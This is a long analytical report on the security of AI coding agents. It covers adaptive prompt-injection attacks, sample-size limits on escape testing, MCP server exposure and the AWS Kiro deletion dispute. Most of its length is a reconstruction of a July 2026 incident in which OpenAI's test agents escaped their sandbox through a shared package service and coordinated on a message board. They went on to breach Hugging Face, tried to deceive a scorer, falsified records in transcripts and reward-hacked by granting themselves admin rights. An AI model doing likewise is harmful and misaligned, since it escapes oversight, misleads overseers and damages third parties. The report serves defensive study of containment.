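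### Adaptive attacks on prompt-injection defences

Developers often test a defence against prompt injection with a fixed list of hostile texts. Adaptive testing instead imitates a real attacker, who can study the defence, see which texts fail and write new ones.

Let p(a) be the chance that attack a gets past a defence. A test with a fixed list A measures the average:

average of p(a), over every a in A

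An attacker needs only the best attack they can find:

maximum of p(a), over every a the attacker can devise

If 99 attacks in a test always fail and one always works, the measured success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed every time.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested adaptive attacks on published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The attacks broke most of the defences, even though the developers had generally reported that few attacks succeeded. These results count most against defences that rely on the model or a text filter to recognise hostile text. A rule that blocks an agent from sending email outside the company does not depend on how an attacker words the message, although the software enforcing it could still contain a flaw.

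Newer models may resist such attacks better. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI was assessing its own model. Forever Security's 2026 tests with planted files were much less encouraging, but the firm tested finished coding agents, so the results are not directly comparable.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose an operator runs an agent n times in a sandbox and sees no escape. Let p be the chance of an escape in one run, and assume that p is the same each time and that no run affects another. The chance of seeing no escape is then:

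(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a clean result is unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the real rate is 3/300, or 1%. If the real rate were above 1%, fewer than one in 20 such 300-run tests would come out clean. The real rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show this.

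An escape rate of 1% is high for an operator who runs many agents. In 1,200 runs, it would produce 12 escapes on average, and the chance of no escapes would be 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million. The table uses the exact formula to show how many escape-free runs an operator needs for stronger assurance.

| Clean test runs | 95% upper bound on escapes per run | Chance of at least one escape in 1,200 later runs, at that bound |
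|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1% | Almost certain |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 70% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 11% |
| 70,000 | 0.004% | 5% |

At $1 each, 70,000 runs would cost $70,000. At $168 each, the cost of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, they would cost almost $12 million. Ruling out rare escapes by testing alone is therefore very expensive, though frequent ones can be ruled out fairly cheaply.

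A model that fails every run in a small test may still succeed some of the time. GPT-5 failed all 15 of its runs at level 5 of SandboxEscapeBench, but its true success rate could have been as high as 18%. With only five failures on a single task, the rate for that task could be as high as 45%. If each model had the same number of runs in AISI's supply-chain simulation, the smallest number that fits both published percentages is 48. With 48 runs, GPT-5.5's true success rate could still have been as high as about 6%, despite its score of zero.

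GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which, by the same calculation in reverse, implies a success rate of at least 78% under those conditions.

### When agents share discoveries

The 3/n bound fails if the runs affect each other. Suppose an operator tests 300 agents in ten groups, and the members of each group copy the first one's approach. The operator has tested only about ten approaches. If no agent escapes, the true escape rate could still be as high as 26%, rather than the 1% that the bound gives for 300 runs.

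Sharing can also make agents in use more dangerous than the ones in the test. Imagine a sandbox that an agent can escape only by discovering two separate facts, and suppose that each agent has a 1% chance of discovering each fact. An agent working alone needs both, so its chance of escape is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰, or about 11%. If they post their discoveries on a shared board, one agent can contribute the first fact and another the second. The chance that at least one agent finds a given fact is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or more than 99.999%, so the group will almost certainly have both. Every agent that reads the board can use them.

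An operator who tested 300 of these agents separately would probably see no escape, but that result would hold only for agents working alone. AISI's agents passed on accounts and instructions through public GitHub pages, and OpenAI's agents shared discoveries on a much larger scale in the July 2026 intrusion. To use the 3/n bound for connected agents, an operator has to count each test of the whole group as one run, so 300 clean runs would require 300 separate tests of the full group.

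### Which findings apply to a hardened deployment

A well-protected coding agent might run in a patched container with few privileges, inside a virtual machine with a short allow-list. The developer's classifiers would be on, and security staff could stop the agent.

SandboxEscapeBench's scores do not measure this agent's chance of escape. The specific kernel and runtime flaws in the benchmark date from 2016 to 2024, and a patched system should contain none of them. A model that escaped the container would still be inside the virtual machine, and the benchmark did not test whether it could escape that too. Marchand and colleagues cite NCSC advice that a hypervisor should be the minimum, with containers inside it as an additional layer.

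At levels 1 and 2 of the benchmark, which cover simple configuration mistakes, GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview escaped in every scored run, usually because the container had too much access to its host. If an operator makes one of these mistakes, a capable agent that looks for a way out will probably find it. Operators can check for the mistakes directly, and can also run the public benchmark against their own configuration.

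AISI's percentages for unsanctioned attacks do not apply either, because AISI switched off safeguards that ordinary users cannot switch off. The cause of those attacks is still relevant, because the allow-list and permissions have to stop an agent from misusing a permitted connection.

Some test conditions, such as having nobody watching, made attacks easier than they would be in real use, but others may have made them harder. SandboxEscapeBench used a simple harness and gave the models no web search, and AISI expects that better tools or a human guide could improve the Zero Energy results. A published rate therefore isn't necessarily the worst case.

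The most relevant evidence for the hardened agent would be a test of the same model, with the same tools, token budget and settings, by people who adapt their attacks to its defences. If the operator switches to a stronger model or lets the agents write to a shared folder, the earlier clean runs no longer count towards the sample size, n.

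## Surveys and vulnerability reports on agents in use

In a controlled attack, researchers choose the sandbox and often its weaknesses. Other researchers study how operators protect agents in practice by scanning the internet for exposed tool servers, analysing published code and looking for flaws in finished products. A survey can show how common a weakness is, and a vulnerability report can prove that a particular product has one, but neither usually shows how often attackers exploit the weakness.

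### How exposed are MCP servers?

Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer. Agents reach others over the internet, so these remote servers usually need to check who is calling. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified about 7,973 live remote servers. Of these, 40.55% (roughly 3,200) exposed their tools without authentication.

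Leaving out authentication can be reasonable for a server that only searches public documentation, but it is much riskier for one that runs commands. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found 640 internet-facing MCP servers through eleven sources and tested what 414 of them let callers do. It reports that hundreds let anyone run shell commands and so control whatever the server process can reach. The researchers also reported 68 specific vulnerabilities to the servers' operators, including one in a commercial AI assistant.

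*Exposed by Design* reports that 91.8% of the servers tested lacked OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password. This is consistent with the lower figure of 40.55%, because a server without OAuth may still require a fixed key. The two teams also found their servers in different ways.

A server that uses OAuth can still be insecure. The larger survey tested 119 such servers and found at least one flaw in each. If they were a random sample, the 3/n rule would put the share of flawless servers at no more than about 2.5%. But the sample included only servers the researchers were able to test, and servers that are easy for an outsider to test may also be easier to attack.

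Internet scans can overstate or understate the danger to companies. The smaller survey recorded 41.6% turnover among servers in three days, which its researchers took as a sign that many were developers' experiments. Abandoned experiments may hold nothing valuable, so counting them could overstate the danger. But scans also miss servers inside company networks, which may hold far more sensitive data and be no better protected.

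Code analysis can cover servers that a scan would miss. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an automated analysis of 2,562 MCP applications in 23 categories. The analysis found network functions in 1,438 applications (56%) and functions that use system resources in 1,237 (48%). Fewer applications used file or memory functions.

These are not the shares with excessive access, since a weather tool has to use the network. To measure excess, let H be the access a server holds and N the access its task needs. The excess is then:

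H \ N, everything in H that is not in N

Li and colleagues measured what the code could use, which is only a rough guide to N because a local server without a sandbox has all the user's rights, however little its code uses. The analysis detected no network functions in the other 1,124 applications (44%). An operator could probably block network access for most of them without breaking anything, although the analysis may have missed some calls.

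The analysis also counted each application once, regardless of how many people used it. Li and colleagues found that less popular plugins often contained a disproportionate share of high-risk operations. The average plugin may therefore be riskier than the one a typical user installs.

Rashidi cites tests of seven prominent MCP clients, the programs that connect agents to MCP servers. Most did not check tool descriptions for hidden instructions. He also reports that 66% of the 1,899 open-source servers mentioned in the first section had "code smells", which are signs of poor design that make errors more likely but are not necessarily security flaws.

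### What researchers have studied

Rashidi's review, from July 2026, sorts 39 papers on the security of coding agents' execution environments into 17 categories:

| Papers per category | Categories |
|---|---|
| 6 | Escape and attack benchmarks; access control |
| 5 | Isolation designs |
| 4 | MCP threats and defences |
| 2 | Failures of deployed policies; checks that go out of date; systems-security arguments; identity and delegated credentials; background on prompt injection |
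| 1 | Harness comparisons; records of agents' actions; network egress; analysis of agent-written code; overeager actions; plugin packaging; background on jailbreaks; tests of agents' safety awareness |

Researchers in neighbouring categories often ignore each other's results. For example, none of the five isolation papers or six access-control papers compares its system with one from the other group on a shared benchmark. Operators therefore cannot learn from this research which kind of system would stop more attacks, or whether the two work better together.

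None of these eleven papers tested its defence against the bypasses that defeated most of the 1,709 command deny-lists from GitHub, either. Rashidi says this would take little work because the bypasses already exist. Such a test matters because the isolation and access-control researchers tested their systems against attacks they devised themselves, and they may not have thought of the ones that would succeed.

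Another missing connection is between the papers on files and web pages and those on MCP. Both groups describe checks that go out of date, but neither cites the other. An agent might inspect a file and then act on it after someone has changed it, or a user might approve an MCP tool whose author later changes its description. Checking again immediately before use might solve both problems. However, the flaw is hard to eliminate. In one benchmark of 66 tasks, a combination of defences reduced the share of runs with it only from 12% to 8%.

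No access-control paper cites Qu and colleagues' measurements of overeager behaviour. The researchers did not test whether access controls would have stopped the actions they recorded. Someone could test this by replaying those actions through a permission system.

According to Rashidi, every access-control and enforcement system assumes that its policy is correct. He considers this a more consequential omission than any he had found up to that point. Anthropic's figures on users who allow any shell command or interpreter suggest that policies are often wrong.

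Rashidi did not search exhaustively or repeat any experiments for the review, and he infers much of the separation from missing citations. Some of those citations are missing because the work did not exist yet, since 31 of the 39 papers appeared in 2025 or 2026. The lack of comparisons on shared benchmarks is stronger evidence, because it leaves an operator's practical question unanswered whatever the reason for it.

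### Escapes from finished products

Hacking contests test products under rules that neither the attacker nor the maker sets alone. Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 had a category for coding agents, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets. According to Rashidi, contestants had to cross a security boundary through a common use of the agent, such as opening a web page or project they controlled. Jailbreaks that crossed no boundary and attacks that needed an unsafe mode did not count.

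Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. One flaw in Codex earned $40,000, and two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws that someone had already reported to the maker. The contest shows that skilled people could break these products in ordinary use, but its results can't be used to rank the products because contestants chose which ones to attack.

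On 20 July 2026, Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published details of seven sandbox escapes affecting the coding agents Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Karliner (2026), in *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real World Examples*, explains that the agent almost always escaped indirectly. It wrote a file, contacted a background service or shaped some other input, and a trusted program outside the sandbox then acted on it.

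Anthropic and OpenAI block writes to certain settings and start-up files because of this kind of failure. The list of blocked files is hard to keep complete because developers keep installing new programs that run files of their own.

Karliner counts more than nine vulnerabilities that the makers confirmed across the seven write-ups. Their confirmation is better evidence than a security company's word alone, but his summary does not give each maker's response or say which flaws were fixed and which were only acknowledged. Karliner also argues that if people found seven escapes by hand over several months, more must exist. This is plausible, but Pillar did not publish how many attempts failed, so its series cannot show how hard such escapes are to find.

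When the maker confirms a reported flaw, that often settles whether the flaw exists. If the maker replies that the product works as intended, the maker and the reporter may agree on what the software does but still disagree about who should have prevented the harm.

### Should MCP restrict the commands it runs?

To start a local MCP server, the client runs a command from its configuration. The client and server then exchange messages through standard input and output (stdio). In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that Anthropic's official MCP development kits run this command whatever it contains. SecurityWeek explains that the command runs even if it fails to start a working server.

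Users who write the command themselves gain no new power, because they could have run it anyway, but it is dangerous if someone else can write it. OX Security found web applications that let outsiders write the command, and it ran commands on six live production platforms. In the coding tool Windsurf, a prompt injection could cause an attacker's command to run without a click from the user. The researchers also got a harmless test entry into nine of 11 online directories of MCP servers.

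OX Security, which sells products that detect this problem, cites more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These figures should be read with caution, because downloads count copies rather than machines and many installations never accept a command from a stranger. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* states that makers patched more than ten serious vulnerabilities, but OX Security's own list of ten affected products marks only three as patched.

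OX Security asked Anthropic to change the development kits to protect every product built on them. It says Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, "expected" is the only word Anthropic put on record. The fuller explanation, that stdio is a secure default and developers must check their own inputs, comes from OX Security's account. Anthropic later added advice to use such connections "with caution".

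The Model Context Protocol project's security policy says the development kit does not try to protect the client from a malicious server, because a server the user has chosen to run can already run any code. The policy states that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox", and anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges has to enforce that restriction themselves. The project still accepts reports of sandbox escapes and of flaws that attackers can reach through remote connections.

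Other makers gave similar answers. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, quotes LangChain as saying that the application's author is responsible for checking untrusted input. FastMCP said that stdio is meant to start programs. Cursor replied that the user must click to accept configuration changes.

The makers' strongest technical argument, as VentureBeat presents it, is that filtering commands would either break stdio or move the attack one step further on. OX Security's own findings partly support this. Upsonic, one of the products on its list, had an allow-list of commands, but an attacker could still do harm by choosing the arguments to an approved program. A simple allow-list in the development kits could fail the same way.

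OX Security also proposed running only commands declared in advance in a manifest, and SecurityWeek adds sandboxing in the protocol itself and an explicit "dangerous mode". These measures would be harder to bypass than a list of program names. But by adopting them, the project's maintainers would make some existing tools more difficult to use for everyone, including users who write their own commands.

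The project has moved partway towards OX Security's position. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server* warns that without explicit requirements, developers may unknowingly build unsafe installation steps. The project's *Security Best Practices* now requires clients offering one-click installation to show the exact command and get the user's approval, but it only recommends that clients run the server in a sandbox. The mandatory protection therefore depends on users rejecting dangerous commands, and most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous one.

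OX Security broke the boundaries of applications whose makers let outsiders influence a command, and those makers were responsible for the check they left out. Nobody claimed that the MCP development kits contained a malicious command, and the project's policy expressly denies it, so in that narrow sense no boundary in MCP was broken. But when so many developers omit the same check, a safer default in the shared code would prevent more harm than asking each of them to remember it.

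The development kits' code is public, so anyone can test it, as OX Security did. Each application's developer and whoever runs the application are responsible for showing that an installation is safe.

### Did an agent or its access settings cause an AWS outage?

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one AWS region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

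Employees said that Amazon treated such tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which would normally be required. Employees also described an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A role, a set of permissions in AWS, was set up wrongly, and the company said the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said that no other service failed and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

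Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Yet it had told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the other incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. These statements could both be true if something went wrong inside Amazon without disrupting AWS customers, but Amazon's public statement does not make clear whether that happened.

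The two accounts of the December outage are also compatible. A misconfigured role explains why the agent was able to delete the environment but not why it did, which Amazon did not address. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same damage. But an engineer who asks an agent to fix a problem may not expect it to delete anything, whereas one who types a delete command has chosen to. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures for comparing the rates.

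Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default. Either the engineer approved the deletion, in which case the prompt failed as a safeguard, or a setting let the agent proceed without asking. One employee said engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which fits the second explanation better but does not prove it. AWS says users must configure which actions Kiro can take, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

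The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that the new safeguards are hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of user error. But they don't settle whether Amazon is right, because peer review would be a sensible response to a mistake by either an engineer or an agent. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have had so much access without review, "AI or not".

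Amazon claimed that Kiro was limited by its requests for authorisation and by the permissions its user configures. Only Amazon could check whether these boundaries had worked, because the role's settings, the agent's logs and the engineer's approvals were all inside the company. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that AWS never published its internal report on the cause. Outsiders had to decide whether to believe anonymous employees or Amazon, which sells Kiro.

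Those records could probably have settled most of the dispute. They would show what the engineer asked for, which permissions the agent held, and whether anyone approved the deletion. If the same thing happened to a business that uses Kiro, the customer would, by Amazon's answer, have to show that its own access settings were correct. It could do so only if its records separated the agent's actions from its employee's.

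KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reported in December 2026 that AWS had since previewed a way to make that separation, by giving individual agents separate identities.

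## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Much more is public about this intrusion than about the Kiro outage, because both companies published technical accounts and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning.

The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to use a given weakness in a program to obtain a secret piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. Three researchers working for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, later examined the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,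 2026), attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with its work and to collaborate with other agents.

### The intended boundary

According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container, where the agent could use tools such as a command line and Python. Separate controls limited its network access, and the containers in these tests had no direct connection to the internet. They installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran inside its own network. Many runs logged in to it with the same credential.

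OpenAI relied on Artifactory to keep the agents off the open internet and isolated from each other. Artifactory itself could reach the internet, which is the risk GitLab warns about. Wijk and colleagues add that Artifactory does not hide one user's activity from another, so agents in separate containers could see traces of each other's downloads.

### The warnings from April to early July

OpenAI's list of events starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory, but its narrative starts on 8 May, when an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file behind, which showed that agents could write to a service that OpenAI had provided for downloads. OpenAI later reconstructed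 both events from its records, so the evidence existed at the time.

On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. The shared credential let agents write files, so they could communicate without exploiting a software flaw, even though their separate containers were assumed to keep them apart.

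By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from these notes. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission. So more than six weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff had seen signs that both parts of the boundary were failing. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the team did nothing about it. OpenAI mentions no response in its report, and it concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

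The missed warning also affected the models. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels and for probing their surroundings. In one task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the site offered no way to do so. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and earned the reward.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym exploited another flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. The next day, a monitoring tool detected scanning on the research network and raised an alert. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop, apparently because they assumed that hacking during a hacking test was still under control.

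On 4 July the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised account, as well as added programs that could run commands. They took the service offline, replaced it with a new copy, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the functions the agents had exploited. Responders had identified the agents' message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or the significance of the agents' communication.

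The repair addressed only the known flaws. The new Artifactory could still fetch material from the internet, and agents could still leave traces in it that others could read.

### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues reviewed started at about 21:00 UTC, and according to OpenAI's records, an agent reached a public website about three hours later, at 00:06. By the evening of 8 July, agents were writing messages to each other in folder names.

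Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, but these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine their containers ran in. One of them then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls refused the connection but did not stop the agent from going through Artifactory instead. Other agents gained a more convenient base for the attack by taking over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's technology chief said that the platform itself was not compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026).

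On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login tokens exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The next morning an agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal its own credentials. Hugging Face had assumed its servers could safely process files from users. By about 16:00 an agent was running commands on the company's production systems, and in under 13 hours the agents had administrator access to several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 production workers (programs that process datasets), copied four private code repositories and entered the company's internal messaging service.

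The damage to customers was much smaller than this access would have allowed. According to a summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests, and some operational records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Schneier also asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under US computer-crime law.

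The attack had already shrunk by the time Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. They suspect that an outside process ended the runs but do not know what it was. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so it cannot claim the stoppage as a working safeguard.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI already knew that its own agents had taken over Artifactory two weeks earlier, but it did not connect the two incidents.

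An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. Agents in another run had used a key left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to Artifactory. They then took control of a research cluster, a group of connected computers, and read 956 stored secrets. On 20 July, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which is how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

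### What the three accounts can establish

Hugging Face rebuilt its timeline from about 17,600 recovered actions, according to the extract in skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Most of the actions failed, Fortune (2026) reports. The three accounts draw on different material:

| | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main material | Its own systems' records and its agents' runs, including training | Actions recovered from logs, including those on an outside server the agents had used | About 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
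| Period | 20 April to late July | 9 to 13 July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Who chose the material | OpenAI | Hugging Face | OpenAI set the dates and supplied the data, some of it at the reviewers' request |
| What it could not show | Whether an outsider would judge OpenAI's conduct the same way | What happened inside OpenAI before the attack | Whether OpenAI's safeguards, response and repairs were adequate |

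The accounts agree closely on the timing of the attack itself. OpenAI dates the first command on Hugging Face's systems to 16:07 on 11 July, and Wijk and colleagues put it at around 16:00. Hugging Face's timeline starts two days earlier because it includes the agents' preparations elsewhere. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the timeline's daily action counts, which peak at 7,677 on 11 July, or 44% of the total. Hugging Face says the agents spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure, which fits OpenAI's dates.

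OpenAI writes that the agents attacked because they wanted to find the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of starting the main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained it, so they looked for a way to deceive the scorer. OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is more convincing because they traced it through the agents' messages and reasoning. An operator trying to predict what its agents might attack would probably not have thought of a company that the agents only hoped held clues about a scorer.

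The accounts also seem to conflict on whether the agents altered the records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they reviewed, in which an agent had replaced the real command or result in the record with a false one. These were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs, but anyone who relies on agent transcripts as evidence of containment needs to know which records an agent can alter.

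The outside review did not examine the most contested decisions. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the reviewers saw only one transcript from before 6 July. They did not investigate the observation in May, the decision on 27 June to let the run continue, or the break-in on 19 July. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike help validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

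OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review, but Wijk and colleagues say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. To read so much material in six days, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the attackers' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

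Commenters on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to these limits. One argued that the review was not independent at all, because future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the reviewers back for more data and that the result was much better than a company's report alone. The data from those later visits improved the review. The reviewers traced 100 random messages from the main board and found that agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of them. The review is therefore good evidence about how the agents behaved from 7 to 13 July, but it cannot confirm OpenAI's account of its own earlier mistakes.

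In late July, shortly before the review began, METR urged companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, preferably by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The repairs and the September incident

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and required a small virtual machine for every job in the affected research environment. At first it denied those jobs all outbound network access. It also cut off Artifactory, then removed it from the environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model.

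The longer-term plan in OpenAI's August report is less strict in places. It requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code and lets some jobs use a service that supplies stored copies of internet material. Separate network controls at the sandbox and across the wider cluster restrict the high-risk jobs.

Several items under the heading "Changes made" were unfinished. OpenAI was still developing tools that would regularly attack its own research environments to check that the controls worked. It was also working on a way to halt tests across the company and automatic shutdown if nobody answered an alert.

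OpenAI has also expanded automated monitoring of its agents' written reasoning. It claims the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents often described their plans openly, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. Alerts also help only if staff act on them, and on 27 June staff had a correct alert but let the run continue. Under the new rules, they would be expected to pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

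The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September, less than a month after the August report, an agent in a training run got past the new boundary's filter on DNS, the system that converts site names into network addresses, and sent a query to an outside chatbot. This disproved the assumption that filtered name lookups could not serve as a connection to an outside service. Green also describes the incident and the pause that followed.

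OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to other incidents over the summer, in which agents had probed US government websites. It also reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, which was the company's stated position at the end of September.

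The September incident shows that the repairs had not closed every route to the internet. Some repairs were unfinished and the strictest rules covered only high-risk jobs, so the incident does not show that every repair failed. OpenAI responded better than it had in May, when its staff saw that an agent was online without permission and testing continued for weeks. In September, it announced a broad pause within five days of the incident.

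### Poor engineering or a limit of sandboxing?

Security specialists disagree about what the July attack shows about sandboxes in general. Thomas Ptacek thinks a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped the same way with the right tools. He believes the escape surprised people only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. He wrote this the day after OpenAI's first disclosure, before most of the details were public, and he did not test his claim.

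TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, written by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, argues that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different outcome. It applies a scale that rates seven parts of a sandbox from 0 (no enforcement) to 4 (the thing to be protected does not exist inside the sandbox). It gives OpenAI's network boundary a 2, because the boundary relied on a single software proxy, and OpenAI's handling of credentials a 0 or 1.

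These scores are rough because he worked from public disclosures that did not cover every part. He bases the credential score on the stolen credentials that let the agents move through Hugging Face. Those credentials came from public sources and Hugging Face's own servers, so they are weak evidence about OpenAI's sandbox. The shared Artifactory credential is a better reason for a low score.

The record supports much of the engineering criticism. OpenAI let agents trained for hacking use a complex service that could reach the internet, and many runs shared one login. Green points out that OpenAI had also left a publicly known Linux kernel flaw unpatched for weeks. Agents exploited that flaw on 19 July, though not to reach Hugging Face. If OpenAI had downloaded the packages in advance and given the containers no network access, as the NCSC advises for high-risk work, it would have removed the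 route the agents used.

Ordinary good practice would not have been enough, though. The agents found flaws in Artifactory that nobody had reported, so OpenAI could not have patched them beforehand. A small virtual machine would not have closed that route either, because an agent that already controlled a virtual machine got out through the package service. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine could not contain GPT-5.6-Cyber. That result does not apply directly to the stripped-down kind that OpenAI now requires, which leaves out features that off-the-shelf machines include.

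Willison (2026) quotes Green on a different weakness. Green notes that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package cache, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. He argues that the same behaviour through email, Slack or shared documents would supply the ingredients for a worm, a program that spreads itself from one system to the next. A hostile message could hijack one agent, which could then pass the message on. Green cites OpenAI's own evidence that models will spread such messages, but nobody has yet seen such a worm in the wild.

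The July messages show that agents can strongly influence each other. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task but wanted to help the group. The attack continued even though at least one agent refused to take part.

The engineering critics are largely right about the July test agents, which did not need to communicate or use the live internet, so OpenAI could have removed both channels. Green's argument applies to agents whose work depends on communication, such as the office assistant described earlier. Operators of those agents need permission rules as well as a sandbox, because the sandbox has to let messages through.

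The September incident supports either view. Security engineers have long known that name lookups can carry data out of a network, so the escape was another avoidable mistake. But OpenAI made it after two months of repairs, when it had every reason to be careful, so even if a sandbox can be secure in principle, building one without leaving some route open may be very hard.

### The case for independent controls

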